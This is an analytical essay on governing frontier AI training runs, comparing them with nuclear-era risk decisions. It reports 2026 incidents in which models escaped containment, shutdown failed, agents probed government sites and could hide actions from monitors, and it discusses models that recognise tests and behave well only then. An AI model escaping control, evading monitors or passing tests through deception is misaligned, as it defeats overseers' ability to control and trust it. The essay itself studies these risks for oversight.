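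On 18 August OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It wanted to use smaller runs and tests to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. It was also requiring monitoring for more of its training and testing, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

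Using small runs to prepare for a large one is a staged approach, like the one that led to the first reactor, and it assumes that the small runs will reveal what the large one would do. Fermi had a theory that let him use each measurement to predict how the full-size pile would behave. OpenAI's announcement included no such prediction and did not define how much evidence of alignment would be enough. The July incident also casts doubt on the assumption, because the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. Shorter or smaller tests might never have produced the behaviour, just as the early piles gave no warning of xenon.

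Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* itself. The old rules needed changing because they focused on particular capabilities and on release. But a company that revises its rules just as a model approaches the highest threshold is also choosing the standard for judging that model. Outsiders can check whether the new rules are stricter only if OpenAI publishes both versions and explains the changes.

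### The second pause and the restart

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. The shutdown mechanism also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had assumed that its repaired environment would keep models off the internet, and that staff could quickly stop one that got out.

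On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had done unexpected things on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI thus made its own confidence the condition for restarting and set no test that anyone else could apply. It also warned that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

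Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had barred internet access and used teams of AI agents to try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

This was better evidence than a promise of stronger barriers, because someone had attacked the barriers and recorded the result. Finding flaws shows that the search was worthwhile, but not how many flaws are left. If a new model is no better at finding them than the agents were, the remaining flaws may not matter much. But companies do such runs to produce more capable models, so a barrier that holds at the start of a run may not hold at the end.

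The reported evidence also covered only part of what OpenAI had wanted in August. The company had put its largest run on hold partly to gather evidence of alignment, which concerns what a model tries to do. The October tests concerned containment, which limits what a model can reach if alignment fails.

The public record does not show what happened to the held run. On 26 August, OpenAI said it was still on hold. Reuters reported that training of the most advanced models had resumed, but did not mention that run. OpenAI may have started it on 1 October, changed it, split it up or dropped it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November but never publicly linked the run to that model. This is the most important gap for anyone trying to learn from these decisions, because the hold was the clearest case of a company refusing to start a specific large run until it had better evidence.

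OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not have used the announcement to object beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

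OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's safeguards for each stage of development. They include a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop helps once somebody has noticed a problem, but in July nobody at OpenAI connected the warning signs for weeks.

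### Safety cases for training

Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to make such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because new and complex behaviour can appear at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

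Safety cases usually concern whether a finished system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). During training, the system changes while people are relying on the safety case. An engineer can inspect a bridge before it opens, but a model may gain the ability to defeat a safeguard partway through the run it is meant to protect.

OpenAI's guidelines deal with this partly by making approval temporary. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, reports that the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A run stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

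Someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

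The dissent report resembles the opposing team that Ord and colleagues recommended for the collider, and it should catch some mistakes that a friendly reviewer would miss. But the dissenter works for the same company, may rely on the same tests and may share its assumptions about which dangers matter. The vetoes are also limited, because leaders who all want the run may never use them, as happened at Trinity.

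The guidelines give the board's safety committee access to the documents and auditors enough access to check their contents, which is better than asking outsiders to trust a summary. However, the auditors have no veto. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and the reported evidence for the October restart does not include a completed safety case.

### Company rules compared

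OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have written policies for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison, found that all three companies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate. The companies typically planned tests during training as well as before and after release. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind below come mainly from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the rules as of 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed.

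| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A High or Critical capability. Under the September guidelines, also starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Dangerous capability thresholds. One requirement is a case that the company has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals | Test results that reach an alert threshold |
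| When it applies | Critical safeguards apply during development, and the new guidelines before and during a run | During training and before release | During training and before release |
| Who signs off | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee. The guidelines add individual vetoes | The company, with high-risk cases going to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent its public mission | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
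| Whether outsiders see the evidence first | Auditors should have access, but the company needs no outside consent | The company intended to explore outside oversight | The company intended to explore outside oversight |

Most of these triggers depend on what a model can do, which nobody can test before the training run starts. The company therefore has to forecast it from earlier models and smaller runs. If the forecast is wrong, tests during training may still catch the problem, if they are frequent enough and the model does no damage between them. OpenAI's September guidelines avoid some of this difficulty by making the run itself the trigger.

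Companies have also begun to control what happens between training and release. OpenAI introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before more staff could use it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives people time to study the new model. The delay protects the next run but does not address harm during the run that produced the model.

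### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a developer once it starts training a sufficiently large model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight, but the company assesses those risks itself. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. So a break-in like the one in July might not count.

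New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but the company could start and finish several training runs between audits.

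The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that goes further, promising to test models at chosen points during development and to continue only if they determine that the risk is acceptable.

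None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before starting a training run. The European rules come closest, since they can require a developer to notify a regulator about a model that is still in training, though not to seek its approval. In practice, the duties also apply mostly to later stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to released models. It extends them to internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that evade oversight.

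### Should the company decide?

The company has the best information and can act fastest. When an alert goes off, OpenAI's staff have half an hour to judge whether it is real, and no government agency could hold a review in that time. OpenAI has also shown that a company will sometimes stop even when this sets back its own work. Its August measures delayed its most advanced research and took staff away from other projects.

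An outside authority would lack this theory too. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in July, wrote as an individual in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. A regulator asked to approve a run would also have to rely on expert judgment, and probably on the company's own evidence.

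A government would not necessarily be more cautious. When OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. The Atomic Energy Commission let construction of Fermi 1 begin despite its own advisers' doubts.

The main objection is that the company gains from going ahead while other people bear part of the risk. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Competition makes the conflict worse. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Even a company that wants to be careful can feel pressure to accept weaker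 evidence than it would if everyone had to wait.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says outside researchers usually get involved after something has gone wrong, not while companies are making the important decisions. It would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with earlier access and more authority than METR had. The agencies would still have to decide which test results belong in which hazard level, and biologists at Asilomar found that such decisions can involve a lot of guesswork.

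The argument from speed applies much more strongly to stopping a run than to starting one. If a model may be breaking into other people's systems, whoever notices should be able to stop the run at once. After that, there is usually time for someone else to look at the evidence. METR's researchers learned a good deal about the July incident in six days on site, about as long as the September pause lasted. Requiring an outside review before each restart would delay a company by days or weeks, which would matter in a race, but less if its rivals faced the same requirement.

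The companies' leaders now say they want some common limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models and whether they are willing, or required, to hold them back, rather than being fixed. Reece reads him as mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as more concerned with how far it gets ahead of people. Altman and Brockman propose that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but they do not specify where that threshold lies or what a developer must show to pass.

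Cotra thinks talk of auditing and verifying is ahead of the science, because companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can check that a company wrote a dissent report and that three leaders signed the safety case. To check whether the leaders were right to sign, the auditor would need the test results, the reasoning that connects those results to the larger run, and a prediction, made beforehand, that the run could prove wrong.

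## Can expert estimates stand in for a theory of AI risk?

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had earlier estimated the risk from particle colliders, asked AI companies to calculate the risk from their work. He wanted a percentage, like the one supposedly used to clear the Trinity test. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025).

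Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that an artificial superintelligence, an AI system more capable than humans in every intellectual respect, escapes human control (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, their paper, calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives his limit as three in 100,000, ten times the figure Pearl Buck printed.

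Tegmark told The Guardian that his own calculations put the chance of a highly advanced AI threatening humanity's existence at 90%. That figure is not in the main text of the paper, which estimates how often weaker AI models could keep stronger ones in check in four games. If the stronger model were 400 points ahead on a rating scale borrowed from chess, the weaker side would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. At that gap, people comparing two models' answers would prefer the stronger one's about ten times in eleven. In two of the games, the weaker side would fail about 90% of the time, which may be where Tegmark's number comes from.

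The result comes from simple games in which the researchers had instructed the models to act as adversaries. The models they tested spanned only about 250 points, so even the 400-point result is an extrapolation. In the game with the best result, a weaker model that guessed at random would have succeeded half the time, so 51.7% is hardly evidence of control. In the group's shorter account, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the chance of success falls close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. The four researchers write that their method would estimate the Compton constant once someone applied it in more realistic settings, so by their own account the 90% is not yet an estimate of it.

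The constant also covers only one attempt at control. If developers make a new attempt at regular intervals of length $\tau$, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after time $t$ is

$$P(t) = (1-p_c)^{t/\tau}$$

where $p_c$ is the Compton constant. With an invented $p_c$ of 10% and one attempt a year, the chance is below half after seven years. How often people take the risk therefore matters as well as how large it is.

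### What stands in for the physics?

The ignition calculation rested on a known rate of energy loss and on the size of a nitrogen nucleus, which limited the gain from fusion. The 2025 paper relies instead on lines fitted to game scores. The scores are real measurements, which most estimates of AI risk lack, but nobody has a theory that explains why a line through the scores of 2025's chatbots should continue to superintelligence. The line is also a best guess, and the paper has no worst case to go with it. The ignition argument used a worst case, so it still held despite a sixfold error about the bomb.

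A later paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), models AI research that speeds itself up while some of the labour goes into oversight. Whether oversight keeps pace depends on how much each extra hour of work on it achieves and how quickly the problems of oversight get harder, and the paper recommends measuring both. In one of its examples, oversight falls behind even though AI progress never runs away to infinity. The paper also warns that using the ratio of oversight to capability as a gauge of safety is "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment".

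*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then designed better ones. Some mathematicians hope to help. Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, and he has since founded an institute for it. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman thinks an international treaty would do far more good in the short term than a better theory. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, joined the institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

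### Estimates of different things

Without a theory to calculate from, people have mostly offered their judgment. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME on 3 October 2026 that the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI was about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he added that he was "not claiming precision" and that the number reflected several unresolved basic disputes.

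That is an honest way to use a number, but the number then depends heavily on how the disputes are assumed to combine. Suppose two independent disputes each have a 50% chance of turning out badly. The chance of disaster is 25% if it requires both to turn out badly, and 75% if either one is enough.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September that there was a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI had given an estimate as high as 70%, and notes that such estimates rest on different assumptions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon,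 as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Other estimates come from groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered its broadest question about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Some older estimates from individuals appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The table also includes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise whose results were published in 2023.

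| Who, and when | The event | Time limit or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters with strong records, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% |
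| Delphi panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion | By 2030, with business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None, but actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide it | About 50% |

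Ranking the percentages would be misleading because the events differ so much. A single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the Delphi panel's figures are consistent with a low risk of extinction. The 2023 question had no deadline, so a researcher who expected superintelligence in three years and one who expected it in 300 could have given the same answer. The gap between that survey's mean and median shows that a minority gave much higher figures than the typical researcher.

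A developer has to decide on a single training run, but none of these estimates is for a single run. If a total risk of 10% were spread evenly over 100 runs, each would carry about 0.1%. The risk would probably be spread very unevenly, but the estimates don't show which runs would carry most of it.

Survey estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who answers. People attending an event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the event on a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to who chose to attend, and also to the wording and two years of progress in AI. Self-selection can also skew surveys of researchers. One researcher who ignored the invitation to the 2023 survey told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that senior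 people with full inboxes were probably less likely to reply.

Survey results also depend on the question asked. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers about what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential risk was not their main concern. The two surveys can be reconciled, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about something that is already happening.

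Collecting more answers would not necessarily help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. According to the paper, their answers are not independent judgments, because the models probably echo published expert polls and other training data. Human experts' estimates may not be independent either, since experts read one another's estimates.

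The tournament tested whether argument could bring people's estimates closer together. Forecasters with good records spent months exchanging reasons with specialists, but neither group changed the other's estimates much. The specialists may have known something the forecasters did not, or people who fear AI may be more likely to become specialists in its risks. The forecasters' records cover questions that resolve within a few years, so they do not show how well the forecasters judge the risk of extinction by 2100.

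### Should anyone use the numbers?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from a record of similar events, from a theory or from judgment. Extinction from AI has no such record and no theory to calculate from, and nobody can score judgments about an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the estimates are guesses that look more rigorous than they are. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich similarly told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents to the 2023 survey had analysed the risk carefully.

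The history of calibration supports much of this. Even physicists measuring the speed of light with instruments gave ranges that were too narrow. But a company that starts a training run has acted as if the risk is low enough to accept, even if no one wrote down a figure. If staff have to state a number, others can at least ask where it came from. Tegmark also hoped that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and agreed on it, this would create the political will for common rules.

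People can repeat a probability without the conditions it depends on, though. Newspaper readers saw Tegmark's 90% without the games, rating scale or extrapolation used to produce it, much as readers saw Compton's three in a million without any calculation behind it. People who want companies to publish probabilities therefore also need them to state the exact event, the time limit and the reasoning.

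The precise number may not matter for some decisions. The tournament forecasters' 0.38%, the lowest figure in the table, implies some 30 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion. Adrian Kent thought that 120 expected deaths would be too many for a collider. Someone who used anything like his standard would refuse the risk at either 0.38% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the lowest guess is still a guess, so nobody should treat it as a minimum. AI might also save many lives, so a standard meant for colliders may be too strict for it.

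The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security specialists to compare the probability of an AI catastrophe with the highest probability they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the risk was at or above their limit. This comparison is useful because people can disagree about both numbers and still agree about the decision. The sample was small (111 people), and *AI and the Future of National Security* discloses that the institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns on AI risk. The survey closed before the 2026 incidents in which developers lost control of models.

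Irving instead concludes from the disagreement that AI development should pause now, because he thinks nobody will settle the basic disputes until it is too late to change course. The difficulty is how the pause would end. Waiting would not settle the disputes if only building a superintelligence could. But if research on weaker systems could settle some of them, a pause would give researchers time to do it, and supporters of the pause could say in advance which results would justify resuming development.

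Whether to wait also depends on what rivals do. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. That argument is stronger when the estimated risk is low, because being first is worth little if the risk is as high as Irving's 50%.

The Compton constant may also measure the wrong danger. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power a superintelligence would give people, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. An AI system could stay under control and still help its owner do enormous harm. Nielsen thinks some people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. The Trinity physicists made a comparable mistake when they worked for years on ignition and very little on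 fallout. A company could likewise calculate a reassuring Compton constant and overlook the harm people could do with an AI system that stays under control.

### Which safety arguments carry over?

The closest thing to a bounding argument for a training run is that the resulting model would be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, much as Bethe argued that the air around a bomb would be far too cool to ignite. The great advantage of this argument is that nobody needs to know what the model would try to do. But frontier training runs are meant to make models more capable, so each success shrinks the safety margin. For hacking, OpenAI no longer had that margin in August 2026, when it could not rule out its own highest danger level. Developers also have no physical limit, comparable to the size of a nucleus, on how capable a given run could make a model.

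AI risk has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays hitting the Moon, because no natural process has been training superintelligent AI for billions of years. None of the training runs so far has caused a global catastrophe, which is good evidence about similar models. But the runs of concern here would produce models that differ from earlier ones in the respect most likely to be dangerous. The closest natural case may be what happened to other species when humans became more capable than they were, and it is not reassuring.

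Containment transfers less well to AI than it seems to. The Asilomar biologists could assume the worst about a gene and still rely on weakened bacteria, because a bacterium's chance of getting out had little to do with how harmful its gene was. With an AI model, the same abilities could make it both more likely to escape and more harmful if it did. Assuming the worst about a model's abilities therefore means assuming that the barriers are weaker too.

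AI developers can and do take small steps. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI's policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. The spread suggests that nobody knows how large a safe step is. Fermi's group could judge this because its nightly readings showed how many layers remained. AI developers can plot test scores against computing power, but they have no agreed measure of how far away the danger is. Tegmark's group was trying to build such a measure, which may prove more useful than the 90% estimate.

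Some experts think careful engineering will be enough anyway. Engels and colleagues note that Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, puts the chance of losing control at close to zero. He has compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which engineers did by building them, finding the faults and improving the design. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, since the models involved did limited damage and developers learned from what went wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse objects that trial and error may not work here, because losing control of a system more powerful than its developers would be irreversible. New abilities can also appear suddenly, which would leave no small failure to learn from. Whether trial and error works depends largely on whether a recoverable failure happens first and people recognise it as a warning.

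### Models that recognise a test

Unlike uranium, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models are becoming so good at recognising their circumstances that developers are losing the ability to test how they would behave without human control. If a developer staged an opportunity to misbehave, a model that recognised the test would behave well. The statement therefore predicts that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not, and that future experiments will add almost nothing to what people already know.

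Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gives a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one fails it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well, it always passes too, and the chance stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs. The developer then has only the initial estimate to rely on, like an analyst judging a reactor that has never operated.

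This is a serious problem for a staged approach, which depends on each step giving reliable information about the next. But the researcher's claim may be too strong. Models still misbehave in tests, so they must sometimes fail to recognise a test or fail to hide what they would do. Developers can also examine what happens inside a model, or study its behaviour during ordinary work. The argument also implies that tests can show a model is dangerous but can never provide evidence that it is safe. That could be true of superintelligence, but people who believe it should say what other evidence would change their minds.

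The statement also makes the more modest claim that even someone who knew every mistake the developers had made would not have predicted the behavior of the agent swarms that broke out in 2026. Fermi could have stopped if the pen had gone past the mark he predicted, but a developer with no prediction has no such mark to show when to stop.

### What developers might have to show

Several proposals would make developers produce evidence before they continue. Hastings-Woodhouse considers, without endorsing, a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over the development of the most advanced AI. The project would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage. At each checkpoint, a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could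 refuse permission to train a new model, and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

Her proposal sensibly uses expert estimates as one input that people revise at each stage. The project would also track how hard the problem is turning out to be. For example, if methods for preventing deception keep working as models grow, that is some evidence that control is feasible, and if they stop working, the project should consider giving up. A developer could state such a trend in advance and then check it. The board would still have to decide what probability is too high. A government project racing China might also choose experts who shared its goal.

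*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing the people instead. As AI systems do more of a company's research, its staff may stop understanding the results, and audits would check how much they still understand. According to the paper, no known work addresses how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI-written code and experiments. Auditing staff avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, but people can understand how a system was built and still be wrong about what it will do, as the designers of Castle Bravo were.

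Other proposals concern the pace of the whole industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers want the option to slow down, and they say no company or country can safely do so alone. The statement does not call for an immediate pause or specify what evidence a developer should produce.

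Slowing AI development has wide support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Polls cannot measure how large the risk is, but people should have some say in how much risk they accept.

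Trump, who objected over China, is not alone in opposing the proposed slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that critics in China have called it a "Cold War tactic" and that some experts question whether it is a valid idea. The OpenAI researcher welcomes outside oversight but doubts that a slower pace will limit the long-term risk, because the models that pass each checkpoint will be better at looking safe.
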